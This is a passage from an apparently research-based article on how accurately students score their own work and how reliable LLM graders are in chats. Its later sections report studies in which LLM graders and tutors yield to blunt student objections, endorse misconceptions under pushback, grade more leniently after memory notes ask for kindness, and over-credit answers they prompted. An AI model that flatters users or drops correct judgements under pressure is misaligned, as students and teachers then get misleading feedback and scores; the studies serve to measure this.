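Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller made the statistical objection in 2002, attributing the pattern to regression combined with people's general tendency to rate themselves above average. Kruger and Dunning replied that much of the pattern remained after they corrected for unreliable test scores. They also pointed to an experiment in their original paper, in which a short lesson in logic led weak students to judge tests they had already completed more accurately. Regression doesn't predict this improvement, because the lesson could not change the answers on those tests. Ehrlinger, Dunning and colleagues (2008) offered people money for accurate estimates, and the weakest performers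 still overestimated themselves.

The logic lesson is better evidence for Kruger and Dunning's explanation than the 50-point gap, which would be large even if skill had no effect on self-judgement. For a student revising alone, the error matters more than its cause. Someone who should fail but estimates a score near the class average will wrongly give themselves a pass, whether the estimate comes from a lack of insight or from guesswork.

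### Scoring recalled definitions

Estimating a percentile is harder than scoring an answer with the solution in view, because it also requires knowing how other people did. Katherine Rawson and John Dunlosky tested the easier task in *Improving students' self-evaluation of learning for key concepts in textbook materials* (2007). Students read short texts, recalled the definitions of key terms and gave each answer full, partial or no credit. Half of the students could see the correct definition while they scored, and they judged their answers more accurately than the other half did.

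Grimaldi and Karpicke (2013), in *Guided Retrieval Practice of Educational Materials Using Automated Scoring*, report that Rawson and Dunlosky's students gave full or partial credit to 43% of their completely wrong answers, even with the correct definition in front of them.

Grimaldi and Karpicke compared students' scores for their own answers, and those of a simple computer program, with scores from trained raters. In their experiment, 34 students learned facts about muscles, such as what the triceps does, and scored each of their answers with the correct one shown beside it. The program counted keywords, allowing for synonyms and spelling mistakes, and passed any answer that contained at least three-quarters of them.

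| | Students | Keyword program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passed an answer that was not fully correct | 42% | 18% |
| Rejected a fully correct answer | 8% | 26% |
| Agreed with the raters overall | 72% | 78% |

The 42% here includes partly correct answers that students marked as fully correct, so it measures a milder error than Rawson and Dunlosky's 43%. The program was a very crude grader. It could accept "bends the lower arm at the elbow" as the function of the triceps, which in fact extends the arm, because most of the keywords matched. It still gave fewer than half as many false passes as the students did, but it also rejected many more correct answers.

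Dunlosky, Hartwig and colleagues (2011) tried to make it easier for students to compare their answers with correct definitions by dividing each definition into idea units, the separate ideas an answer must contain. *Does Covert Retrieval Benefit Adolescents' Learning in 8th Grade Science Classes?* gives a definition of a jet stream that contains two ideas. The first is that the winds are strong and fast and form a narrow band, and the second is that they blow near the top of the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere. One pupil wrote "the movement of air in the upper troposphere". Raters gave full credit for the second idea but only half for the first, because the answer doesn't say that the air moves fast or in a narrow band. A pupil who has just read the definition might easily assume that "movement" covers both the speed and the narrow band.

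In *Improving calibration over texts by providing standards both with and without idea-units*, Nederhand, Tabbers and colleagues (2018) tested both kinds of model answer on 127 psychology students. Each student read six texts and recalled four definitions from each, worth up to one point apiece. After each answer, the students scored it from memory, then saw either the whole definition or its idea units and scored it again. The table shows the average size of their scoring errors in points. The values in the first and last rows are calculated from the published results for weaker, average and stronger students.

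| | Whole definition | Idea units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error before seeing the definition, all texts | .31 | .29 |
| Error with the definition in view, all texts | .24 | .20 |
| Average over-crediting with the definition in view | .14 | .06 |
| Error before seeing the definition, last text only | .34 | .27 |

Idea units cut over-crediting by more than half, but the average error fell only from .24 to .20. Students still made many mistakes, but harsh scores now offset more of the generous ones. When students could see the definition, the weakest third gave themselves .20 points too much per answer, while the strongest third were about right on average. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because students can't over-credit a perfect answer or under-credit one worth nothing.

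### Essays and programming tasks

Students sometimes score themselves too low. In Pinedo, Panadero and colleagues' *Beyond the Accuracy Gap in Self-assessment* (2025), 112 psychology students in Madrid wrote an essay and later scored it from 0 to 10. They gave themselves 6.67 on average, slightly below the instructor's average of 7.01. Forty-eight came within about a point of the instructor's score, 40 were too harsh and 24 were too generous.

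Although the averages were close, the students judged their own essays poorly, and their scores correlated with the instructor's at only .25. From this correlation and the spread of the two sets of scores, we can calculate that an essay the instructor scored 5 would get about 6.4 from its writer, while one the instructor scored 9 would get about 7. The weaker students scored themselves 1.2 points too high on average, and the strongest 2.0 points too low. This is the Kruger–Dunning pattern again, and a correlation this weak is enough to produce it.

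Inconsistent marking by the instructor probably explains little of the disagreement, because a second grader who scored a third of the essays agreed closely with the instructor (an intraclass correlation of .91). But the students didn't have the rubric that both graders had. Some may have judged their essays reasonably by different standards, so the study is better evidence about self-scoring without a rubric than with one.

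After the students heard the instructor's score, Pinedo and colleagues also asked them to explain why it differed from their own. Of the 40 who had scored themselves too low, 31 blamed a pessimistic or perfectionist view of their own work, and one said she preferred the teacher's score to be higher than hers. The self-scores had no consequences, so the students had little reason to inflate them.

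Self-reports looked much more accurate in a programming course at an Indian engineering institute. *Measuring Student Self-Assessment against Viva-Demonstrated Mastery* (Sharma, Ayinampudi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2023 records from 203 students who worked through 60 tasks, from printing a line of text to programming an encryption method. When students marked a task as completed, they had to show a teaching assistant that the code ran correctly and answer a question about it. They eventually did both for 98.1% of the 11,093 completions they had claimed.

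This figure may overstate how accurately students judged themselves, because they could retry the oral check as often as they liked and the records contain only the final result. A student who failed the check at first, then learned the material and passed, counts as having made an accurate claim. The study also can't show whether any students underrated themselves, since nobody checked the tasks that students hadn't claimed.

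All 208 unconfirmed claims came from only 44 students and involved the last nine tasks, where on average 17.6% of claims were unconfirmed. Of the 89 students who claimed all nine tasks, 83 demonstrated every one and three demonstrated none, so hard tasks did not lead most students to overclaim.

The course awarded points for completed tasks and displayed a public leaderboard, so some students may have claimed tasks they knew they had not mastered. But no student falsely claimed an easy reading task worth 25 points, the joint highest value, which suggests that points alone did not tempt many students. Sharma and colleagues recommend concentrating checks on the hardest tasks. This suits a course where students can run their code before claiming a task. Students can't test a written explanation this way, so they may need checks on easier material too.

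### How many passes are false

The chance that a self-scored pass is right depends on how generous the scoring is and on what share of students understand the topic.

Suppose 40 of 100 students understand it. Self-scoring passes 90% of them, or 36 students, and 50% of the other 60, or 30 students. Of the 66 passes, 30 are false, which is 45%. If only half as many of the rest pass, 15 of 51 passes are false, or 29%. In general, if u is the share of students who understand, a is the pass rate among them and b is the pass rate among the rest, then

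share of passes that are false = b(1 − u) / (b(1 − u) + au).

The table adds two rows that apply the error rates from Grimaldi and Karpicke's experiment to 100 answers, 40 of them fully correct.

| | Correct passes (of 40) | False passes (of 60) | Share of passes that are false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-scoring passes half of the rest | 36 | 30 | 45% |
| Self-scoring passes a quarter of the rest | 36 | 15 | 29% |
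| Students scoring muscle facts | 37 | 25 | 41% |
| Keyword program scoring muscle facts | 30 | 11 | 27% |

The same generosity makes a pass less reliable early in revision, when few students understand the material. If 80 of the 100 students understood the topic, the pass rates in the first row would produce 72 correct passes and 10 false ones, so only 12% of passes would be false. Students therefore have the most reason to doubt a pass on a topic that is still new to them.

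A failing self-score is much more trustworthy than a passing one. In the first row, 34 students fail themselves, and 30 of them don't understand the material. Students who grade themselves generously and still fail have good reason to go back to it.

When students are unsure whether a practice answer deserves credit, giving none is usually safer. In two earlier experiments by Grimaldi and Karpicke, the keyword program determined when a fact counted as learned, and students took a test two days later. Across the groups, students remembered 28 to 53% of the facts the program had passed too early, 54 to 77% of those it had passed at the right time, and 79 to 88% of those it had wrongly rejected at least once. The wrongly rejected facts got extra practice, but they may also have been easier to remember, since students had already recalled them correctly. The gaps may therefore overstate the effect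 of the program's mistakes on learning.

### Making self-scores more accurate

The most direct evidence supports checking an answer idea by idea. In the disease rubric, criterion E could be split into the idea that healthy people greatly outnumber ill ones and the idea that most positive results therefore come from healthy people. The vague answer contains neither. Making students underline the words that earn each point would also help, for the same reason that some LLM graders have to quote them, though none of these experiments tested underlining. The student could not have underlined anything for A, B or C.

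Scoring with idea units still takes judgement. In the study with the jet stream question, two trained raters agreed on only 71% of answers, so students are unlikely to score every idea correctly. Grimaldi and Karpicke highlighted in red the keywords missing from each student's answer. Agreement with the raters was 74% with highlighting and 69% without, a difference that could be chance. When Zamary and colleagues (2016) asked university students to judge examples they had invented to illustrate a concept, idea units scarcely helped. A good example can take many forms, so it may not match a list of ideas taken from one definition.

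Practice in scoring also seems to help, if students can compare their scores with a correct answer. In Nederhand and colleagues' experiment, students judged each new answer before seeing the correct definition, and those who were shown idea units became better at it. Their average error fell from .35 on the first text to .27 on the last. Among students who were shown whole definitions, the error barely changed from the first text to the last. It had fallen slightly by the fifth text, and the researchers suspect that the students were tired by the sixth.

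That is some evidence for training students on scored examples, but it isn't a direct test, because the students practised on their own answers and nobody told them whether their scores were right. A teacher could have a class score a few anonymous answers and then explain the correct scores. Vague answers and confident wrong ones would be especially useful, since students learn little about the boundaries between scores from a clearly perfect answer. Sharma and colleagues cite research by Sadler and Good (2006) in which students with explicit criteria assessed themselves very accurately.

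Students can guard against hindsight by writing out a full answer and estimating its score before they open the rubric. The written answer makes it harder to claim later that they had included a missing step. Nederhand and colleagues had every student do this, so their experiment can't show how much difference it made. Estimating alone is probably not enough, because in an earlier experiment by the same team, students who scored 24 of their answers without seeing the correct definitions did not get better at scoring.

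Confidence estimates can still help students decide what to check first. In *Knowledge, Confidence and Preparedness for Brain Death Determination*, a survey of anaesthesiology residents, 91% of confident answers were correct, compared with 63% of the others. The residents were underconfident overall. They got 81% of the questions right but felt confident about only 64% of their answers. Even so, about half of them gave at least one confident wrong answer. A student who finds such an answer has probably found a misconception, which is more useful to know about than a wrong guess.

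After reading a solution, students can check whether they understood it by answering a new question. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer, 2025) studied this with physics videos. In the first experiment, with 244 students, those who had to apply the explanation to a new situation overestimated their understanding less than those who only watched the video. A second experiment, with 175 students, compared these tasks with simpler ones that only required remembering the video, and both worked about equally well in the long term.

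A second question also reduces false passes directly. If a student's scoring errors on the two questions were unrelated, requiring a pass on both would lower the share of false passes in the first example from 45% to 32%. The real improvement would be smaller, because a student with a firm misconception may well misjudge both answers. For the disease question, a useful follow-up would ask how the answer changes if 50% of people are ill instead of 1%. Someone who still thinks that false positives alone explain the low figure will probably predict another low figure, which is hard to confuse with the correct answer of 91%.

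## Students asking an LLM to grade them

Students who ask an LLM to grade their answers avoid one cause of generous self-scores, because the model scores only the written answer, not what the student meant to say. But they usually ask in an ordinary chat, where the same model also sets the question, explains the mistakes and helps fix the answer. The final score can depend on the conversation as much as on what the student knows.

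### How a chat produces a false pass

Usually, the model sets a question, the student answers, the model scores the answer and explains what was missing, and the student revises. Every step could contribute to a false pass on the earlier question about the disease test.

The model might add a hint to the question, such as "Imagine 10,000 people, and start by counting the healthy ones who test positive." The hint gives away the idea behind criterion B and much of criterion E, so the student only has to do the arithmetic.

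Without the hint, the student might repeat the earlier vague answer, which blamed the false positives and deserved at most one point out of six. A lenient model may credit the student with the missing idea even though the answer doesn't state it, as Mixtral did with pupils' science answers. If the model withholds the point, the student can object that "false positives" meant that idea, and the model may then award the point.

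Revision can produce a false pass even when the model grades perfectly. The student reads in the model's feedback that healthy people greatly outnumber ill people and that 90 of the 981 positive results are true, and adds both facts to the answer. The new answer deserves the full marks it gets, but the student took the ideas from the model.

### Credit for prompted answers

In *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, Challen and Zilles (2026) of the University of Illinois measured what happens when a model grades answers to its own questions. They built a typed version of an oral exam with two LLM agents. An interviewer talks to the student, while a hidden evaluator tracks the rubric, grades the answers and tells the interviewer what to ask next. The interviewer never receives the rubric or the reference answers, so it should not be able to leak them.

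The rubric gives full credit only for knowledge that the student volunteers. One question asks how the Turing test works. A student meets the first criterion by explaining, unprompted, that the test involves an interrogator, a human and a machine, but meets it only partially if they name these participants after the interviewer asks "who participates in the test?"

Eleven students in a course on AI literacy used the system, mostly for voluntary practice. The live evaluator gave the top grade to 20 of 40 graded attempts. After the course, Claude Fable 5 re-graded the finished transcripts by the same rules and gave the top grade to only two. GPT-5.2, the model behind the live evaluator, also re-graded them. Its new grades matched Claude's exactly on 65% of attempts but matched its own live grades on only about a third, so most of the difference came from grading during the conversation rather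 than from the choice of model.

The researchers then simulated a student who knew all the material but gave only one fact per question. Under the rubric, this student should get no more than "Satisfactory". The live evaluator gave "Excellent", while a re-grade of the transcript gave "Needs Improvement". When probing for more, the live evaluator had included terms from the reference answer in its instructions to the interviewer, then credited the student for the answers that followed.

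The re-grades may be too harsh. Challen and Zilles each re-graded ten transcripts and agreed exactly on only six, and one of them was more lenient than both models. But an ordinary chatbot would probably have more trouble with hints than this system, because the same model has the solution, generates the follow-up questions and awards the points.

Challen and Zilles now plan to use the live grades only to steer the conversation, and to base the final grade on a fresh reading of the whole transcript. A student could do the same by pasting a finished chat into a new session. The pasted text has to include the model's questions, because the student's replies alone don't show which ideas they needed help with.

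### When the student suggests an answer

A student who asks "Is it C?" can change the model's answer. Arvin (2025), in *Check My Work?*, put 14,042 multiple-choice questions to five OpenAI models, with and without a student mentioning one of the options. Mentioning a wrong option lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest model, by up to 15 percentage points, and mentioning the right one raised it by almost as much. The combined effect was about 30 points for GPT-4.1-nano and 8 for GPT-4o.

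The models had to reply with a single letter, so they couldn't reason through the problem first, and newer models may be harder to sway. But the result suggests a risk for any student who asks for a grade without supplying a solution, because the model then has to work out the right answer after seeing the student's attempt. A reference solution should reduce this risk, and in the Durham physics study it mainly helped the models catch wrong answers.

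### When the student objects

Objections can be even more persuasive. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, had eight models answer multiple-choice questions and then challenged each answer with another model's answer. In about half the cases, the original answer was correct and the challenge was wrong.

Eight models were given the same challenge either from a user in the next turn or as one of two answers to compare side by side. When the challenge contained a full argument, every model except GPT-4o mini was more likely to accept it from the user. GPT-4.1 abandoned a correct answer 23.5% of the time in the conversation and 13.4% of the time in the comparison.

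Blunt assertions swayed the models most. When the user wrote "The answer should be C", the models abandoned a correct answer 76% of the time on average. When the user presented the bare answer more formally and asked the model to weigh it against its own analysis, they did so only 16% of the time. The models may have taken the blunt version as an instruction, but a student who insists on a point could easily phrase it that way.

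Students need a way to contest a score when the grader has rejected a valid method. But a model's agreement after a blunt objection is weak evidence that the objection was right. The models accepted such objections 93% of the time when their own answer was wrong and 76% of the time when it was right. In the side-by-side comparison, they accepted the challenge 56% and 31% of the time on average, so acceptance there was better evidence that the challenge was correct. Kim and Khashabi therefore advise users who want to correct a model to present the dispute as an evaluation task in a new session.

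These disputes were about the model's own answer. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) instead studied what happens when a student defends a misconception. In its simulated dialogues, a student makes a mistake, an LLM tutor replies, and the student pushes back in one of three ways. The table shows how often the tutor's next reply endorsed or blurred the misconception.

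| How the student pushed back | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appealed to notes or a teacher | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Asked for reassurance | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| Used advanced jargon out of context | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| All dialogues | 14.2% | 14.0% |

How confident the student sounded made little consistent difference. The researchers scored only the reply after the objection, so the rates don't show how many of these failures the pressure caused.

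The overall rate may also be too low. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the replies, and the researchers settled every case where the two models disagreed. The researchers also checked 98 replies that both models had passed and found 10 failures. If those 98 were typical, the real rate was about 23%. GPT-5.2 flagged none of its own replies and missed most of Claude's failures.

The choice of judge can also make models seem to defer more often than they do. *FIGS* (2026) repeated an older test in which a user disputes a model's answers, this time with GPT-5.6-Luna. GPT-4o and Gemini 3.8 Flash separately graded the same 2,000 answers. Most of the cases GPT-4o flagged as deference came from its own grading, not from changes in the answers. Studies that use a single LLM judge therefore provide only a rough estimate of how often models give in.

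### Why a new chat may not be a fresh start

Many chatbots now keep notes about the user between conversations. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac et al., 2026) tested whether such notes affect later feedback. In one condition, the user described something painful, such as losing a pet, asked for kindness, and mentioned a hobby where criticism hurts. In the other, the user complained that uncritical feedback had let errors through. The models wrote notes about these messages, then assessed the user's work in a new session.

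After the plea for kindness, which had nothing to do with mathematics, four of five Claude models missed significantly more errors in the user's mathematics. Sonnet 4.6 overlooked 29% of incorrect solutions, compared with 22% without memory.

The request for rigour caused the opposite error. Opus 4.7 found fault with about 60% of sound arguments, up from 1%, and all five models gave lower grades to fully correct olympiad proofs. A model may therefore reject correct answers from a student who once asked for tough criticism, much as some graders given strict instructions withheld points students had earned. Starting a new chat doesn't prevent either problem unless the student also turns memory off.

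### Scores that match the instructors'

These experiments were designed to make models fail. When students simply asked for a score, even an old model ranked them much as their instructors did. *ChatGPT as a direct formative assessment tool in stoichiometry* (Ratniyom, Boonphadung and colleagues, 2025) followed 38 trainee science teachers in a Bangkok chemistry course through ten topics on calculating the quantities in chemical reactions. After each topic, the students answered open questions and, without providing a rubric, asked ChatGPT what percentage they understood. They used the free version, which ran GPT-3.5 at the time.

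ChatGPT's scores had a rank correlation of .88 with the average score from three instructors who used a rubric. They also had a rank correlation of .67 with scores on a later multiple-choice test, so they reflected something that lasted beyond the chat. This is strong evidence that students can get a useful rough ranking with little effort.

But a student working alone needs an accurate score, not a ranking across a class. ChatGPT could have scored everyone 20 points too high without lowering the correlation, and the study doesn't report how far individual scores were from the instructors'. Some students said ChatGPT overestimated their understanding or missed errors such as absent units, and one found it too strict about decimal places. The instructors marked from screenshots of the chats, and if these showed ChatGPT's scores, seeing them may have moved the instructors' marks closer to ChatGPT's.

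### Judging a joint performance

A student can draw the wrong conclusion even from an accurate score, because work done with an LLM reflects the abilities of both. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test with ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) beside the questions. Participants had to consult it at least once per problem. On average, they estimated that they had got 16.5 right but actually got 13.0. That was still better than the average of 9.5 among 3,543 people who worked without AI in an earlier study.

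The participants misjudged a joint performance, but their opinion of their own ability did not rise. On average, they estimated that they could solve 11.6 problems alone, both before and after the session. This may have been too high, since the unaided average in the earlier study was about two problems lower, but that study tested different people.

The participants also guessed that ChatGPT alone would get 17.7 right, but it averaged 13.7 over 100 runs. They overrated the tool by about four points, which is enough to explain why they overrated their work with it by 3.5.

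The researchers concluded from a computational model that the Dunning–Kruger effect disappeared when people used AI. But in the raw averages, the lowest-scoring group overestimated its score by 4.5 points and the highest-scoring group by 1.7, though regression to the mean could produce that pattern.

The study later appeared in *Computers in Human Behavior* with a second experiment. *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) describes this experiment, in which 452 people worked either with or without AI and the researchers offered a bonus for accurate estimates. The AI group again scored higher and again overestimated its score. Most AI users pasted in the questions and accepted the answers without checking them.

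An accurate estimate of their score with an LLM would not be much help to students preparing for an exam. Suppose a student gets 13 problems right with ChatGPT and would get 9 right alone. Even if the student correctly estimates the 13, they would still know little about how they would do on an exam without ChatGPT. Checking the model's answers more carefully can correct an inflated estimate of the joint score, but students can find out how they would do alone only by working without the model.

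### Judging one's own understanding

The evidence that LLMs make students overestimate their own understanding is much less consistent. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) gave 85 people, mostly students, either a plain chatbot or one of three versions of a study tool called Deep3. The three versions were meant to make users think for themselves, for instance by giving hints instead of answers.

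After using the plain chatbot to learn about a concept, participants rated their understanding at 4.65 out of 5, but a researcher graded it at 1.90 out of 3. They scored 1.40 out of 4 on a logic puzzle. Both grades were the lowest of the four groups. Participants given guided hints scored about 45% higher on the puzzle, a clear difference despite the small groups. The differences in grades on the concept task could be due to chance.

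The ratings and grades use different scales, so they don't directly measure overconfidence, and comparing groups is more informative. On the first task, users of one Deep3 version rated themselves slightly lower (4.32) than plain-chatbot users did, but got higher grades (2.36). That fits the idea that the plain chatbot gave people false confidence, but every group used AI, so the study can't show whether people would have judged themselves better without it.

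In a statistics course in Tehran, the students who practised without AI were the most overconfident. *Beyond Access* (Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues, 2026) compared three groups. One practised without an LLM, and another had unrestricted use of GPT-4o mini. The third used the same model and was taught to learn from it by asking for reasoning and hints instead of final answers. Everyone took the quizzes and the final exam without help and rated their understanding of each topic.

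| | No LLM | Unrestricted LLM | Guided LLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-rating over 10 points too high | 33% | 19% | 21% |
| Self-rating within 10 points | 33% | 39% | 43% |
| Self-rating over 10 points too low | 33% | 42% | 36% |

On the last topic, students without an LLM rated themselves at about 68 out of 100 and scored 50 on the quiz. Those with unrestricted access rated themselves at about 42 and scored 57. Perhaps they rated themselves lower because they knew how much they had relied on the model, but the study didn't test this.

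These percentages come from only 37 of the 57 students who enrolled. The researchers did not assign students to groups at random, and they moved four students between the two LLM groups based on how those students had actually used the model. The results are a reason not to assume that AI always makes students overconfident, but they don't show that it makes them more modest.

A larger experiment with 704 people, *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), also found no sign of overconfidence. Participants in all five groups, including one without AI, underestimated their scores on a final test. The average error was between 0.5 and 0.9 questions, and the differences between groups could be due to chance.

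Only one of these studies gave students LLM feedback on their own writing and measured how it changed their self-assessment. *Self-assessment accuracy in the age of artificial intelligence* (Liebenow, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which 459 upper-secondary students wrote an essay in English as a foreign language, assessed it, revised it and assessed it again. One group revised with feedback from GPT-3.5 and the other without feedback.

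On average, the feedback made no significant difference to how accurately students judged their essays. Among students who had misjudged their first draft, accuracy improved more with feedback than without it. Regression to the mean can't explain this difference, because it would have affected both groups. Students who had judged their first draft accurately became less accurate after feedback, but this result is less certain because it comes from an exploratory analysis. Feedback may therefore help most when a student's own judgement is poor, and a student with good judgement has some reason to trust it when a model disagrees.

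### What retrying does to a score

Practice in a chat has no limit on attempts. Suppose an answer that should fail passes 20% of the time, and a student submits it up to five times. If the scores are independent, the chance of at least one pass is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%.

In a class where 40 of 100 students understand the topic and 90% of those 40 pass at the first attempt, this would raise the share of passes that are false from 25% to 50%.

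Repeated scores are rarely independent, though, because the same features of an answer tend to mislead the model each time. If it always passes the same 20% of failing answers and always rejects the rest, resubmitting changes nothing. If half of the failing answers never pass and the other half pass 40% of the time, the chance of a pass within five tries is

½ × (1 − 0.6⁵) = 46%.

The average chance on a single try is 20% in all three cases. Current models often repeat their scores, as with the OpRaise essays, so resubmitting an unchanged answer in a new chat may make little difference. In the same chat, the earlier score stays in the context and may anchor the next one, while an objection may raise the next score.

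Revising the answer matters more than the accuracy of the first score, because a student who copies the missing points from the model's explanation will almost certainly pass either way. The revised answer shows that the student can follow an explanation while reading it, which is a reasonable step in learning but weak evidence of what they will remember.

In the Tehran course, students with unrestricted LLM access averaged 66 out of 100 on the fourth practice assignment, compared with 52 in each of the other groups. On the unaided quiz that followed, the unrestricted group averaged 57, while the guided group averaged 73. Each group had about a dozen students, so the differences are uncertain, but the practice scores would have been a poor guide to who was ready for the quiz.

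### A procedure for self-testing

A student can avoid many of these problems by separating the test from the tutoring:

1. Answer the question in writing, without notes, hints or an LLM.
2. Fix the solution and rubric before any model sees the answer. A teacher's mark scheme is best. Otherwise, give a model only the question and course material, ask it for both, and check them against the textbook.
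3. Open a new session with memory switched off. Paste in the question, solution, rubric and answer, without saying who wrote the answer or what score it should get.
4. Ask for a verdict on each criterion, with the words from the answer that earn the credit. Check that the quoted words are really there and say what the criterion requires.
5. Record the first score, then use the feedback to study. Don't replace the score with one for a revised answer.
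6. A few days later, answer a changed problem without help and grade it in the same way.

If the first score seems wrong, the student can put the disputed passage and the arguments for both readings into another new session, or ask a teacher. This corrects the grade of the original answer, so it doesn't break the rule in step 5. Any new explanation the student adds during the dispute earns no marks.

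The changed version of the disease question could lower the false-positive rate from 9% to 0.5%. Of 10,000 people, 90 ill people and about 50 healthy ones would then test positive, so someone who tests positive would have a 65% chance of having the disease. A student who has only memorised "9.2%" or "most positive results are false" will get this wrong.

Nobody has tested the whole procedure, and the evidence for its steps varies in strength. Grading in a separate session has the most direct support, which comes from the re-graded chat exams, though nobody established which grades were correct. The memory experiments support switching memory off. The evidence for leaving out the author's name is weaker, because Kim and Khashabi removed the user and changed the order of the conversation at the same time, so either change could explain the difference.

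Task-specific rubrics helped GPT-5 grade law exams but made GPT-5.1 worse, so a student should first test the grader on a few answers with known scores, if the teacher provides any. In most of the *AutoSCORE* comparisons, models agreed more closely with human graders when they extracted evidence before scoring, but they did not have to give students quotations to check. Students should count only the first score because each retry adds another chance of getting a high score by luck, though no experiment has measured how much this helps.

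In the physics-video experiments, students who applied an explanation to a new situation overestimated themselves less, which gives some support for testing understanding on a new problem. Those students did not wait several days or use an LLM as the grader. Still, waiting and changing the problem show whether the student can produce the idea after the model's explanation is gone, which better grading can't show.

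## Choosing question formats that hold up

If students can answer a question without understanding the topic, even perfect grading won't show whether they understand it. A question's format affects whether a grader can mark the answers correctly, whether a good answer requires the understanding the teacher wants to test, and whether the result is still meaningful when students grade themselves or have AI help. A format can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a program can grade multiple-choice answers without error, but it can't distinguish a lucky guess from knowledge.

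### Exam questions, plots and essays in one physics department

Most studies of LLM graders cover a single format, so differences between their results may come from the subject, the students or the models rather than the format. Yeadon and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing three formats from one physics department at Durham. The models had no solution or mark scheme for the exam questions and essays in the table, but for the plots they had the same 0-to-5 scale as the human markers.

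| | Exam questions | Plots | Essays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work graded | 771 answers, all by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 | 1,400 plots in 100 submissions, by students or AI | 55 scripts of five short essays, by students or AI |
| Human markers | The person who set each question | Three | Five |
| Rank correlation of each model with the human marks | .61 to .69 | .84 to .91 | −.01 to .15 |

On the exam questions, the models ranked the answers fairly well without access to the solutions, but their average error was 20 to 25% of the available marks. Real students' answers might give different results.

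The figures for plots probably overstate how well the models would rank students against each other. Human markers gave the AI submissions an average of 40.7 out of 70 and the students' submissions 64.3. Given these averages and the overall spread of marks, a grader who could only tell the two groups apart would correlate with the human marks at about .77.

On the essays, the models' rankings were almost unrelated to the human markers', but the markers' rankings were also almost unrelated to each other, with an average correlation of .054. A single marker's reliability was only .035. Averaging five such markers raises the reliability to about .15, so even a flawless grader would correlate with their mean at only about .39 (the square root of .15). The average of the five models' marks correlated with that mean at .09, with a margin of error from −.17 to .34. The markers' reliability is uncertain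 and could be zero, so the result can't show that the models, rather than the markers, were at fault.

Yeadon and colleagues then gave the models five example scripts with their human marks, from near the bottom of the class to near the top. The error in the models' average mark fell from 13.4 points to 3.2, but the average mark's rank correlation with the human marks stayed near zero (.03). The models had been marking about 14 points too low, and the examples corrected the level by showing which marks were normal, without changing the ranking.

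The models' marks also became less spread out than the human ones. This reduces the error further, because the average of five markers varies little from script to script. By a rough calculation from the published spread, giving every script the same mark, the overall human average, would have produced an error of about 2.3 points, which is smaller than the models' error with the examples.

Other essays give much better results. *Grading Machines* (Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations of up to .93 between an LLM's grades on law exams and the professor's when the model had a detailed rubric. Students taking a law exam have to find particular legal issues in a set of facts, which gives graders more to agree on than a 300-word essay on the interpretation of quantum mechanics. Stable grading criteria may matter more than whether the task is called an essay.

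### Numerical answers and multiple choice

A program can check a numerical answer against the reference, accepting equivalent forms and sensible rounding. But a correct number doesn't show how the student reached it or what they think it means. On the disease question, a student can reach 9.2% and still misinterpret it. Asking for a sentence of interpretation would catch the mistake, but someone would then have to grade that sentence.

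Multiple choice adds the problem of guessing. Suppose that 40 of 100 students understand a topic and answer a four-option question correctly, while the other 60 guess. About 15 of the 60 will be right by luck, so 27% of the correct answers will come from students who don't understand. Requiring a correct answer to a second question on the same idea lowers this to 9%, if those students guess again. Students who can rule out an option or two will guess correctly more often.

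Students can grade themselves reliably in both formats because comparing an answer with the key takes almost no judgement. That makes these formats useful for practice, even though they test less than a written explanation does.

### Short answers with explicit points

A question such as "Name two assumptions of this model and explain what happens if each one fails" makes clear what the grader should look for. LLMs grade answers to such questions well when they have the solution. On the 1,151 school and textbook questions at Durham, the models' marks had rank correlations of .82 to .89 with the human marks.

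The format can show that a student can recall particular ideas. It doesn't work when a memorised phrase is enough to earn the mark, which is why the example also includes a question about what happens if the assumptions fail. Self-grading is a bigger problem. Grimaldi and Karpicke found that students often mark their own incomplete answers as correct.

### Code with tests

Automatic tests show that a program gives the right output for the inputs they cover. A student who knows those inputs could write a program that just prints the expected outputs, so some of the tests should stay hidden. The tests also have to accept every working program, but those in SWE-bench Verified rejected some.

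Passing the tests doesn't show that the student can explain or change the program. In the Indian programming course, a teaching assistant therefore asked each student a question about their code.

### Computer-checked proofs

A proof checker such as Lean is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. Confident prose has no effect on it, and it accepts any valid proof, however unusual the method, so it avoids two of the main faults of LLM graders. But it only confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, so a person still has to check that this statement matches the question.

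Suppose a teacher asks students to prove that any number whose square is 2 is irrational, but the formal version declares the number to be an integer. No integer has a square of 2, so any conclusion follows from assuming that one does. A student can complete the proof in a line or two by showing that no such integer exists. The proof checker rightly accepts this, although the student has shown nothing about irrational numbers.

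Formal proofs are safer to grade when the teacher writes the formal statement and students supply only the proof, without adding assumptions of their own. Students who understand the argument may still fail because they struggle with the formal language. The proof checker gives no partial credit, so a proof with one missing step fails just as a meaningless one does. LLMs can write formal proofs too, so a correct proof from an unsupervised student doesn't show that the student understands it.

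### Finding an error in given work

Instead of solving a problem, students can look for the mistake in someone else's solution. A teacher might present the disease question with these three steps:

1. Of 10,000 people, 100 are ill, and 90 of them test positive.
2. Of the 9,900 healthy people, 891 test positive.
3. The chance that a person who tests positive is ill is therefore 90/100, or 90%.

The third step divides by the number of ill people instead of the number of positive tests. A grader can check the student's choice of step against a key, but a student who guesses will be right a third of the time. The explanation should therefore be worth most of the marks, and grading it takes the same judgement as grading any other short answer.

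Asking students to find the mistake in a solution can show that they recognise that mistake, but not that they could have solved the problem from the beginning. Some of the solutions should be correct, or students will know there is always a mistake to find. A teacher may also introduce a second error by accident, and a student who reports it deserves credit.

### Unseen problems

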